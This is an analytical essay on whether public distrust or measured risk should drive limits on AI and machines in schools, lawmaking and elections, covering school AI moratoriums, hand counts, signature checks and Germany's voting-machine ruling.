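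Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave reasons beyond safety, including protecting the relationship between teacher and student and "refusing to surrender our classrooms to profit motives" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). CBS News' *NYC officials ban AI in the classroom until high school* reported that he also argued children need human connection and must "wrestle with tough problems on their own". His remark about profit expresses distrust of the companies, but his point about human connection would still apply if every company were honest and every product worked.

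Los Angeles announced its own moratorium the same day. Software now blocks generative AI on the laptops and tablets that the district issues to an estimated 378,000 students. Students aged 13 and over could previously use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, said only that the technology was emerging and the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the center of its decisions. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the announcement surprised even school board members. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the limits would apply while the district reviewed classroom uses and safeguards.

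Both policies grew out of parents' concern about technology in schools, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026). Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein that schools would struggle to separate generative AI from everything else, because it is now part of search engines, presentation software and translation tools. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but students will still see them. The district also can't stop students from using their own phones for homework. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. She is right that a partial ban can still work, since a district can block chatbots that write essays even if it can't block every summary.

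Evidence about learning supports neither a permanent ban nor unrestricted use. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers, which Education Week covered in November 2026 in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This pattern favors rules that distinguish between uses over blocking a whole class of software. But if the benefits are this unreliable, a child probably loses little by waiting a year. Neither district could have relied on the review, which appeared two months after they acted.

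The moratoriums themselves may not produce much new evidence. New York introduced limits on screen time at the same time, which allow no individual devices for most children up to second grade and at most 45 minutes a day in middle school. If test scores change, researchers will struggle to tell which policy was responsible. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown hopes the pause will give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools, but someone would have to do that work before the year ends.

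### AI in lawmaking

According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026), Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026. It would forbid AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. Courts or officials could invalidate any law made in breach of it, though Krell did not explain who would decide or how. Two-thirds of each chamber and then the state's voters would have to approve the amendment.

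Legislators already use AI to write bills. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. Krell's amendment would probably allow that, since she accepts AI for research and for comparing and summarizing laws, and doesn't want to ban all use of it in drafting. She told NPR that "AI is not the 4th branch of government," and she objects to letting a machine make the choices.

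The line is hard to draw if, for example, a legislator asks a chatbot for a bill on rental deposits, reads the draft, changes two numbers and introduces it. She has approved every word, but the chatbot's draft determined which tenants the bill covers and which exceptions it allows. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that such a rule must specify precisely what it forbids and who it applies to. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI might reduce human mistakes and prejudices in lawmaking. Krell's proposal would still let lobbyists write bills that legislators introduce with few changes, as they have long done.

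In 2025 the Kentucky Legislature took a different approach, passing an act on AI in state agencies that singles out high-risk systems. The act defines a consequential decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect on the services a person or business receives, or on the cost of those services. Under such a rule, software that helps decide who gets a benefit faces more scrutiny than software that drafts a press release, regardless of what the public thinks of either.

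### What drove each restriction

Legislators and school officials rarely give only one reason for limiting AI, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. The table gives the most likely main reason for each measure.

| Measure | Status | Most likely main driver | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's SB 1565 and SB 1360 | Vetoed in 2023; died in 2024 | Distrust of election machines and the officials who run them | Not very. The political setting fits, but the official summaries give no reasons |
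| New York City's school moratorium | In force for 2026–27 | Parents' distrust, together with the mayor's views on childhood and profit | Fairly sure that distrust mattered, because the city tightened its draft after a backlash |
| Los Angeles's school moratorium | In force for 2026–27 | Parents' distrust | Fairly sure, though officials themselves spoke only of caution and review |
| Krell's amendment in California | Proposed | A principle about who should make laws | Fairly sure. She accepts AI as a research tool and objects only to its replacing human judgment |
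| Kentucky's act on state agencies | Enacted in 2025 | The size of the possible harm | Not very. The definitions show how the act works but not why legislators voted for it |

Measured harm from the institution's own use of AI doesn't appear to be the main reason for any of these limits. That doesn't mean the public distrusted AI too much. With only 52 usable studies of AI and learning, nobody knows the risk to students well enough to say that parents overestimate it. The 2024 hand count gives a much firmer measure of the risk from Shasta County's tabulators.

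Better measurement would not settle the debate over the California proposal either. If researchers proved that AI drafts clearer laws than legislators do, Krell could accept the finding and still want people to make the decisions. The same is true of Mamdani's belief that children need human teachers.

### Where public and expert opinion diverge

The public is much gloomier about AI than the people who build and study it. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, reported surveys from 2024 of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts on AI. The share expecting a positive effect over the next 20 years varied greatly by subject:

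| Effect of AI on | AI experts who expect it to be positive | US adults who expect it to be positive |
|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 56% | 17% |
| K-12 education | 61% | 24% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The public and the experts are therefore far apart on AI in education, the subject of the school moratoriums. They nearly agree on AI in elections, although Pew's question covered deepfakes and propaganda as well as anything an election office might do with AI. Election officials also have concerns, with 63% telling the Brennan Center that they were concerned about AI making their jobs more difficult or dangerous.

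The optimism of Pew's experts doesn't measure AI's risks. They were guessing about two decades, many of them earn their living from AI, and they know more about models than about young children. They also answered before the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. That view is compatible with supervised use of AI in schools, so the public's pessimism shouldn't be read as a demand for bans.

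### A risk that may exceed public concern

Distrust can also be weaker than the measured risk warrants. At a November 2025 hearing on AI and elections, David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a committee of Arizona legislators that many of the main fears, chiefly about deepfakes, "have not materialized". Around the same time, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a large-scale cyberattack in which a Chinese state group used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. MacDonald-Evoy (2025) reported both in *Arizona lawmakers consider election threats posed by AI*.

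Evaluators have since measured much greater abilities. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore measured what the models can do under favorable conditions. The likelihood of a real attack also depends on who can get such a model, whether its safeguards hold and how well the target defends itself.

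The public's level of worry about cyberattacks is harder to establish, because general surveys about AI don't show whether people have them in mind. State laws suggest that legislators, at least, have thought more about fake videos. Cyberattacks are a practical danger for election offices, though, and three-quarters of the officials in the Brennan Center's survey said that their state or local government had provided no additional resources to make up for federal cuts to election security.

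A ban like SB 1565 would not stop attackers, who have no reason to obey it. It might also hinder defense against them. Ioannis Ziogas, another Georgetown researcher, points out that machine learning can flag unusual traffic to election websites. A court would have had to decide whether such a program counted as software for an election. Paper ballots let officials recover the correct count after an intrusion, but they don't protect voter registration records or the website that tells people where to vote.

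## The view that restrictions should follow measured risk

Most states now have laws against election deepfakes, while many election offices have had no help replacing the federal security support they lost. Supporters of risk-based regulation would say legislators are making a familiar mistake by acting on the danger that is easiest to picture. They think a government should restrict a technology only when tests, audits and incident records suggest that it does more harm than the alternative. On this view, public distrust may be a good reason to run the tests.

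Stephen Breyer made a well-known case for this view in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), a year before he joined the Supreme Court. He wrote about toxic chemicals, and one of his examples was a waste dump in New Hampshire where no children played because the site was a swamp. Companies had already cleaned up most of the site, enough that children could have eaten small amounts of the remaining soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The government wanted the last company to spend about $9.3 million burning the soil, which would have raised the figure to 245 days.

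Breyer blamed a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to write strict laws, agencies with poor data make cautious assumptions, and the resulting risk estimates alarm the public again. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from politics, to compare risks across agencies and shift effort to the largest ones.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind and, once afraid, pay little attention to how unlikely the danger is. He mainly criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. He argued that the principle, taken literally, also forbids the ban, since a ban can cause harm too, and that people miss this because they are thinking about only one of the risks.

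Applied to elections, the argument runs as follows:

1. Legislators and election offices have limited money and attention, so effort spent on one risk leaves less for the others.
2. A story about a rigged machine is more memorable than a story about a tired clerk who adds up a column wrongly, even if the clerk's mistake is far more common.
3. Legislators who follow public fear will therefore tend to restrict the memorable risk and neglect larger ones.
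4. After a ban, somebody still has to count the ballots or check the signatures, and the new method brings its own errors, costs and chances to cheat.
5. A ban therefore makes elections safer only if the replacement is safer than the machine, which somebody has to measure.

This view depends mostly on the claim about replacements. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. They were right that planes could be dangerous, but driving was more dangerous, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result of the switch.

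Neither author thought that governments should ignore fear. Sunstein counted it as a real harm, which officials should first try to reduce with information. Critics object that ordinary people notice things that experts leave out of their calculations, but even a legislator who agrees with them needs to know how well the replacement works.

### How accurately people count ballots

Recounts are a good way to compare how accurately machines and people count ballots. In *Learning from Recounts*, Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues used two statewide recounts in Wisconsin, of a 2011 state supreme court election and the 2016 presidential election. Some towns had first counted their ballots by hand and others with scanners. The researchers treated the recount as correct, because officials do it more slowly, with observers watching, and concentrate on one contest. They therefore treated any difference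 between the two counts as an error in the first.

The researchers added up every precinct's errors instead of letting overcounts and undercounts cancel out. If one precinct gives a candidate three votes too many and another gives the same candidate three too few, the statewide total is right even though the precincts made six mistakes. In an invented state with 3,019 votes, they showed that the error rate is 0.17% if such mistakes cancel out and 1.2% if every precinct's mistakes are counted.

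The first count was off by 0.21% in 2011 and by 0.59% in 2016. Most of the 2016 error came from write-in and minor-party votes, and the rate was 0.17% without the write-ins. Wisconsin voters can write in a name without filling in the oval beside it, so a scanner may not flag the ballot, and poll workers have to look for the name themselves. Overall, the scanners were still more accurate than people. Ansolabehere and colleagues had predicted this while the 2016 recount was under way.

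The result agrees with an earlier study of New Hampshire elections from 1946 to 2002, Ansolabehere and Reeves's *Using Recounts to Measure the Accuracy of Vote Tabulations* (2012). In that study, first counts and recounts differed by 0.5% for scanned ballots and 0.9% for hand-counted ballots, according to Karnopp's *Is hand counting ballots less accurate and slower than scanning them*.

These comparisons aren't experiments, since nobody assigned counting methods to towns at random. Many of the errors also had little to do with either method. In Wisconsin, most were administrative mistakes, such as miscopying a number. In 2011 a data entry mistake left out all the votes from the city of Brookfield until the county clerk noticed. A hand count would not prevent such mistakes, and it would give people many more numbers to copy.

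Laboratory work helps explain why people miscount. For *Post-Election Auditing*, Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert (2012) had groups of volunteers count paper ballots in two common ways. In one, a person read each vote aloud while others kept tallies. In the other, the group sorted the ballots into a pile for each candidate and counted the piles. The volunteers made errors of up to about 2%, and sorting into piles was less accurate. Trained election staff might do better, but they would also be counting for many more hours.

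People can count very accurately when the job is small, as the hand checks in San Luis Obispo and in Shasta's 2024 recall showed. But the recall staff counted a single contest. Herndon (2026), in *The American Dilemma in Election Administration*, notes that a California ballot typically has 20 to 30. Many European countries count by hand overnight, but their ballots have only one or two contests.

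### Rare and deliberate manipulation

The main objection to all these figures is that a voter who fears someone will secretly reprogram the tabulators doesn't care how often they misread a ballot on a normal day. Accidental errors are scattered among the candidates and mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker's changes would all help the same candidate.

Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 22,617 votes out of nearly three million. Switching 11,309 of his votes to Hillary Clinton, about 0.4% of the total, would have reversed the result, and officials miscounted more votes than that by accident. So an error rate of 0.59% can be harmless or decisive, depending on whether anyone chose which votes to miscount.

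The recount is also evidence that no such attack took place. It changed Trump's margin by only 131 votes, and most counties did it by hand. But some counties put the ballots through scanners again, which would repeat many of the original mistakes. A campaign group, Wisconsin Election Integrity, later counted the votes in six wards and found that officials had missed 2.5% of the valid presidential votes. In one ward in the city of Racine, the figure was 6.1%, even after the recount. State officials thought the machines had failed to detect some kinds of ink. The group chose which few wards to count and was campaigning for more audits, so its figures are weak evidence about the whole state. Still, they show that a low average error rate can hide a serious local failure, and that an official check can miss it.

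Someone who wants restrictions to follow measured risk has two answers. The first is that an attack is also a risk, and officials can look for it. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post Election Tabulation Audit Guide* (2024), an audit can catch a wrong outcome "regardless of whether the cause was error, malfunction, or manipulation". Citizens then don't have to trust the machines or people that counted the ballots. The strength of this answer depends on the audit. Wisconsin's 2016 recount happened because Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, raised about $2 million to pay for it.

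The second answer is that people can cheat too, and they stuffed ballot boxes long before American elections used software. This is true, but stealing a statewide election through hand counts would take helpers in many places, while a single piece of malicious software might reach every machine of the same model. Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and accepts that a government may guard against the worst case. A stolen presidential election might qualify. Even so, a legislature can keep the machines and guard against theft by requiring a check of paper ballots after the machine count.

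### What happened when counties tried

In October 2022, Nye County in rural Nevada began counting its ballots by hand alongside the machine count, after false claims about voting machines had spread there. Associated Press reporters watched two teams of five people each take about three hours to count 50 ballots. When the tallies within a team disagreed, the team started again. At that speed, each ballot takes 18 minutes of labor, so 10,000 ballots would take 3,000 hours. Teams would probably get faster with practice.

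Nye's count also risked revealing early results, a problem machines don't have, because volunteers read votes aloud in front of observers before the polls closed. The Nevada Supreme Court objected and the state stopped the count. The county resumed after Election Day with a quieter method, but the machine totals remained official.

Shasta County never carried out its planned hand count, but the registrar, Cathy Darling Allen, had prepared for it by writing a counting plan of more than 80 pages and holding two mock elections. According to States United's *The Reality of Full Hand Counts*, she estimated that a hand count of the 2024 presidential primary would cost $658,925 and need 375 extra staff for the counting boards. She expected the general election to cost about twice as much. She also warned that the results could be late.

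Darling Allen opposed the hand count, and her first estimate had been about 1,300 workers, so her forecasts deserve some caution. Her two estimates may not cover the same jobs. But even by the lower estimate, a rural county would have to find, train and supervise hundreds of temporary workers to replace machines whose measured error rate was tiny.

Gillespie County in Texas is a better test, because the people in charge wanted the hand count to work. Texas parties run their own primaries, and in March 2024 the county's Republicans counted about 8,000 ballots by hand. They finished before dawn, but Votebeat reported that they had to correct mistakes in the totals from most precincts. They planned another hand count for the 2026 primary but had to scale it back because they couldn't find enough volunteers, according to Voting Rights Lab's *The Markup*. Republicans in Dallas County, which has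 far more voters, had dropped a similar plan in late 2025.

The Texas parties backed away from hand counts because they lacked the people to deliver results within 24 hours of the polls closing, as state law requires, not because they had come to trust the machines. Their retreat is stronger evidence of how much labor hand counts take than any estimate from an opponent. A legislature could pay for more counters, but the same money would fund many audits.

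### People who check signatures

Arizona's vetoed SB 1565 would have left signature checks to people alone. Whether that would have made the checks fairer or more accurate depends on how well people compare signatures. Herndon, Oskooii and Rios, in *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors*, cite an estimate that more than 80% of the signatures officials reject are genuine. Such mistakes can matter in a close race. In 2024, 187 votes decided a California seat in Congress, in a race where officials had found more than 6,000 ballots with missing or mismatched signatures.

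Herndon examined Washington State, which votes almost entirely by mail. Only one county, Pierce, seems to use signature software, so people made most of the decisions about signatures. Over six general elections from 2019 to 2024, counties rejected the signatures of 0.46% of voters with White surnames and 1.03% of voters with Hispanic surnames. The gap was wider in nine counties in the center of the state, where the rates were 0.31% and 0.98%.

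Voters with Hispanic surnames might make more mistakes when voting by mail, perhaps because of language barriers. To test this, Herndon looked at ballots that arrived late, which officials reject without making a judgment. The gap in rejection rates was much smaller for those ballots, and he concluded that bias among the people checking signatures was the most likely explanation for the rest of the gap.

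His own figures from California's 2022 general election complicate this conclusion, because they show how much depends on age:

| Voters | Rejected for a mismatched signature | Rejected as late |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, White surnames | 0.46% | 0.30% |
| Washington, Hispanic surnames | 1.03% | 0.37% |
| California, ages 18 to 24 | About 3% | 1.26% |
| California, ages 65 and over | 0.13% | 0.14% |

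Young Californians were about nine times as likely as the oldest voters to have a ballot rejected as late, but about 23 times as likely to have a signature rejected. Many young voters have signed their names only a few times and haven't settled on a signature. Hispanic voters are younger on average than White voters, so age alone would produce a bigger gap between the two groups in rejected signatures than in late ballots. Herndon attributes this pattern in Washington to bias.

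Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference in rejection rates. If the electorate consisted only of the two California age groups, with just enough extra young people among Hispanic voters to account for Washington's whole gap in late ballots, officials would reject Hispanic voters' signatures about 1.3 or 1.4 times as often as White voters', not 2.2 times. This calculation is crude and ignores voters' experience, which Herndon didn't control for either. Bias could explain some of the remaining difference, but the calculation doesn't prove that it does.

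Herndon also ran an experiment in which he asked 1,797 Washington residents to accept or reject 24 pairs of signatures as if they were election workers. Every pair was genuine, because the same volunteer had written both of its signatures. Fifteen pairs had White-sounding names and nine had Hispanic-sounding names, which Herndon had randomly assigned to the volunteers. The participants accepted 60.5% of the White-named pairs and 55.0% of the Hispanic-named ones.

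The difference in acceptance rates could be partly luck. There were only 24 signers, and the nine who wrote Hispanic names may have had less consistent handwriting, which adding more participants would not fix. A second experiment, on nearly 800 White students, improved how the signatures were randomized. Students who scored high on a measure of ethnocentrism, the tendency to rate one's own group above others, were more likely to accept White-named signatures and reject the rest.

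More strikingly, the participants in Washington rejected about four in ten genuine signatures, whatever the name. Real election offices reject far fewer. Their staff start by presuming that a signature is valid, and a board reviews their rejections. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many voters an election office turns away, but it shows how little an untrained person can tell by comparing two signatures.

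None of this proves that software would do better. Herndon points out that the programs are proprietary and that little is known about their accuracy or whether they are biased. A program that compares only the shapes of signatures can't be influenced by the name printed above them, but it may well reject young voters' signatures when they vary. The effect also depends on how an office uses the software. If it accepts the clear matches and people review only the rest, people judge fewer genuine signatures. If staff treat a low score as a reason to reject, the software could make them harsher.

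Procedures seem to matter a great deal. In November 2025 Los Angeles County rejected 0.36% of ballots for mismatched signatures, and Fresno County rejected 2%. At Fresno's rate, Los Angeles would have rejected more than 43,000 ballots instead of 7,959. Herndon suggests that counties with high rates may use stricter software, train staff less well or do less to help voters fix problems. Someone who follows measured risk can't tell from present evidence whether to allow signature software, but banning it would leave voters with a method already known to make many mistakes.

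### Punishing conduct instead of banning a technology

A related argument is that a legislature shouldn't write its laws around a technology at all. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) made this case in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, on the day of the midterm elections. Writing about deepfakes, they accepted that fake evidence of fraud is a real danger but objected to the usual response, which is to define AI and then ban it.

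They argued that no legal definition of AI works for long. A liar can get around a narrow definition by telling the same lie with another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. They proposed that whatever is legal without AI should generally stay legal with it, and that using AI should never excuse something illegal.

They want laws against particular harms, such as lying about when and where to vote, impersonating a candidate, faking an endorsement or hiding who paid for an advertisement. Prosecutors would have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The laws would apply only shortly before an election, would focus on people such as candidates and paid consultants, and would protect parody and news reporting. They prefer a disclosure rule to a ban where disclosure would be enough.

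They base much of their case on the First Amendment, which protects many lies. A federal court struck down a California law against deceptive election content because it also covered satire and let almost anyone who received the content sue. A narrower Texas law from 2019 is still in force, though they concede it hasn't faced a similar challenge.

Both authors have long favored new technology. Amelia Powers Gardner is a Utah County commissioner who planned to leave office at the end of 2026, according to Lehi Free Press (2026). She ran the county's elections as clerk and auditor from 2019 to 2021, as she discussed on a UC San Diego podcast. Utah County's *Amelia Powers Gardner's profile* credits her with letting people with disabilities vote using blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and lists "disruptive technology advocate" among her roles. Bartlett Cleland is a senior advisor at the Rainey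 Center, a policy organization, and a fellow at two free-market think tanks, the Institute for Policy Innovation and the Pacific Research Institute. He once chaired the technology task force of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings conservative legislators and companies together to write model bills, according to Rainey Center's *Bartlett Cleland*. He has also represented the software industry. These backgrounds may help explain why the authors see more danger in a broad ban than in a gap in the law, though they don't make the argument wrong.

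Their best-known example doesn't fully support their view. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Prosecutors charged the consultant responsible under existing laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him. His lawyers had argued that those laws didn't apply, partly because Biden wasn't on the ballot. Powers Gardner and Cleland take this as a reason to write better rules about conduct. But the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a rule against faking caller ID. That rule punishes deception through one technology, so the line between laws about conduct and laws about technology is less clear than they suggest.

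Their argument applies only partly to AI inside election offices. The problem of definition is the same, as SB 1565 showed. The First Amendment matters much less, because a legislature can tell a county which software to use. Intent is also the wrong test for an office that rejects genuine signatures by mistake. A law in the same spirit would limit how many genuine signatures an office may reject, whether people or software do the checking. To enforce it, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the envelopes.

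## The view that public distrust is a reason to restrict

An election office could keep its wrongful rejections under a legal limit and still give voters no way to see how it judged their envelopes. Many people would object to that even if the error rate were tiny. They might argue that citizens have a right to check the work themselves, that an error rate leaves out much of what makes a risk worrying, or that an election can't serve its purpose if people reject the result. Legislators often treat these three arguments as one, but each rests on different evidence and supports different laws.

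### Germany's voting machine judgment

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys laid out under an imitation of the paper ballot. Each machine stored the votes only on a removable memory module, then added them up and printed the totals when the polls closed. A federal institute had tested a sample machine, and the interior ministry had approved the design, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets.

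Joachim Wiesner, a political scientist, and his son Ulrich, a physicist, challenged Germany's use of voting machines, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009). The Bundestag rejected their objections, so they went to court. The German Federal Constitutional Court declared the use of the machines unconstitutional in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*.

The court started from the principle that elections are public. Voters hand power to a parliament, which in a republic is every citizen's business, so every citizen must be able to check that it happens properly. All essential steps in an election must be open to public examination unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. When the state uses electronic machines, citizens must be able to check the casting and counting of votes "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

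The Nedap machines failed at both steps. A display showed voters that their votes had been registered, but they couldn't see what the machine had stored. Poll workers could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but this catches only some errors. If 600 people voted and the machine moved 30 votes from one party to another, it would still report 600 votes. Reading the memory module again would produce the same wrong result.

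The government replied that officials had tested the design, that seals protected the machines and that tampering was a crime. The court held that such measures can't replace a check by citizens. Publishing the source code wouldn't help much either, because only specialists could evaluate it, and they would do so long before anyone voted.

The ruling did not depend on proof of manipulation. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that someone with brief training could swap the software chips in a similar Dutch model in under five minutes. The Netherlands had by then stopped using that model. The court did not decide whether the German machines were secure enough. It objected that nobody could check them, which was true even if they had counted correctly. Similarly, a company that hides its accounts from its shareholders wrongs them even if the accounts are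 accurate.

One of the complainants added that the machines had removed the means of proving manipulation. If the court had demanded such proof, the machines that were hardest to check would also have been the hardest to challenge. Yet the court let the election result stand, partly because it saw no signs of error or tampering. The lack of such signs was weak evidence, for the reason the complainant gave. The decision is easier to defend as a choice of remedy, since removing members from a sitting parliament is drastic and officials had not broken the rules on purpose.

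The judges wanted trust to be well-founded, and they didn't consult opinion polls. A machine needed to keep an independent record to pass their test, however popular it was, and public dislike alone would not make it fail. They noted that public checks also let officials refute unjustified suspicion.

The judgment therefore supports a ban only on systems that people can't check. The court said that Germany could use machines that print a paper record for the voter to inspect, or scanners that read marked ballots. The judgment would have been a good argument against the paperless touchscreens in Sarasota County, Florida, but not against tabulators that keep the paper ballots. Georgia's ballots with QR codes would probably meet the court's standard too, as long as people can recount them from the printed text.

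The court also allowed mail voting, even though it weakens public checks, because it lets more people vote. It gave less weight to the claim that paperless machines prevent miscounts, since machines with a paper record can prevent them too. The court did not have to decide what to do if making a count checkable also made it less accurate.

### What a risk figure leaves out

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people how risky they considered various activities and technologies. In one study, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30, while risk experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths. The other groups' rankings didn't, even though their beliefs about the death toll from nuclear power weren't wildly wrong. They thought it killed fewer people in an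 average year than anything else on the list.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic explained that public judgments of risk depended on two clusters of qualities. One, which he called "dread", included a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other included being new, being unobservable and having delayed effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Tampered voting software would presumably score high on both clusters and a clerk's arithmetic mistake low on both, though the research mostly concerned dangers to life and health.

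Dread is partly a forecast, which can be wrong. Many of the people who ranked nuclear power first also expected that a disastrous year could kill more than 10,000 people. Consent and fairness are different, because an overall error rate doesn't measure them. Suppose two counties each check 10,000 genuine mail ballots and wrongly reject 50, an error rate of 0.5%. In the first county, the mistakes fall evenly and everybody could have voted in person instead. The second county has closed its polling places, so its voters didn't choose the risk, and 40 of its 50 rejected ballots come from one town of 1,000 voters. In that town 4% of voters lose their votes, against about 0.1% in the rest of the county. Separate error rates for each town would reveal the unfairness, but no error rate can show how much the lack of choice should matter.

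The sociologist Brian Wynne criticized the assumption that people distrust experts because they don't understand the science. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), he described the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northwest England, after rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills in 1986. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep and expected to lift the restrictions within three weeks. Its scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does. But Cumbria's hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium remains available for plants to absorb, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

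The farmers knew how their sheep grazed on the open hills, which the scientists hadn't asked about. They also remembered how officials had handled a fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear plant in 1957. Wynne argued that people judge the institution as well as the hazard, which is often sensible when they can't judge the science themselves. Patrick Jones's distrust of Shasta County's voting machines was similar in that he too worried about the people behind the technology. But the farmers could cite their experience of the land and officials' past conduct, while Shasta's supervisors acted without looking at any data.

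Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticized Sunstein on related grounds for wanting politically insulated experts to correct public fears. They argued that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, a tendency they called cultural cognition. When a regulator replaces those beliefs with a cost-benefit analysis, they said, the law may contain fewer factual errors, but it also stops reflecting the values behind the public's fears. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural cognition results from the ordinary limits on human reasoning and that social influence explains much of it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that values shape experts' assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's views.

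Sunstein has the better argument where the belief is about a fact. A person's worldview has no bearing on whether a tabulator switched votes, and someone who accepts the claim because friends do has no extra evidence for it. Kahan and colleagues are more convincing about choices that facts can't settle, such as whether a county should run its own count or depend on a national supplier. But they conceded that the best defense of Sunstein's approach might be that it protects the law from a divisive fight over whose culture it endorses. Such a fight is a serious danger in election law, because the losers have to live under rules that the winners wrote.

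This research supports giving people a say more than it supports a ban. An election office could ask residents to help set the cut-off for its signature-matching software, or let voters mark their ballots with a pen instead of a touchscreen. A ban would take the touchscreen away from voters who like it. But individual voters can't opt out of how their county counts votes, so when residents disagree about tabulators, some will have to accept a method they don't want.

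### Public confidence as a reason for law

In 2005 Indiana began requiring in-person voters to show government-issued photo identification. The only fraud this could prevent was impersonation, and nobody had produced a case of it in the state's history. A federal judge estimated that about 43,000 residents had no state driver's license or identification card. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008).

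In the lead opinion, which two other justices joined, Justice John Paul Stevens relied partly on the state's interest in preventing fraud. He also wrote that public confidence "has independent significance, because it encourages citizen participation in the democratic process". He gave public confidence one paragraph and cited no survey. The other three justices in the majority thought the law's burden on voters was small and justified by the state's interests.

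Justice David Souter agreed in his dissent that a state may protect public confidence, but he said the strength of this interest depends on the facts, or at least on plausible assumptions. Indiana had offered nothing to suggest that its citizens doubted its elections except its own failure to maintain its voter rolls, which Souter said the state should fix. By one estimate, the rolls were inflated by as much as 41%.

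Supporters of the public-confidence interest compare it with campaign finance law, where the Court lets governments act against the appearance of corruption as well as corruption itself. DeLaney (2008), in *Appearance Matters*, argued that voters who perceive fraud may lose faith in democracy and stop taking part. Ansolabehere and Persily (2008) tested that prediction in *Vote Fraud in the Eye of the Beholder*. They surveyed about 2,000 Americans in 2007 and checked official records to see which of them had voted the year before. Of those who thought illegal voting was very common, 45% had voted, compared with 42% of those who thought it almost never happened. Fear of fraud may have kept some people at home and driven others to the polls, but the survey does not support Stevens's view that confidence encourages participation.

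A better reason to restrict, which turnout figures don't affect, is that the losers of an election have to accept giving up power or going without it. On January 6, 2021, a crowd that believed the presidential election was stolen attacked the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result. The count was correct, but that didn't prevent the attack, so public acceptance is a legitimate aim for a legislature. A particular law may not achieve it, however. In *Revisiting Public Opinion on Voter Identification and Voter Fraud*, Stewart, Ansolabehere and Persily found no greater confidence in states with voter identification laws.

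If the aim is acceptance, legislators could in principle justify banning a perfectly accurate machine, though *Crawford* doesn't go that far. The justices reviewed Indiana's law because it burdened people's right to vote. A law that stops a county from buying signature software may not burden any voter directly, so courts would probably give legislators even more freedom. Hasen complains in *Stagnation, Retrogression, and Transformation of Election Law* that courts already let states assert an interest without proving it, while voters must bring significant evidence of the burden on them. Legislators will therefore mostly have to decide for themselves whether distrust is a good enough reason to ban a tool.

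### False claims as grounds for law

If distrust is enough to justify a restriction, anyone who can spread distrust can create the justification. Garriott, in *A Constitutional Outlier*, argues that this gives partisans an incentive to damage confidence in elections in advance. If a politician says that machines switch votes and supporters believe it, surveys will show a fall in confidence. The politician can then cite those surveys as a reason to ban the machines, even if nobody has found a switched vote. The legislator who writes the ban may not be the one who spread the story. Mitch Boggs of Missouri, for example, was responding to his constituents.

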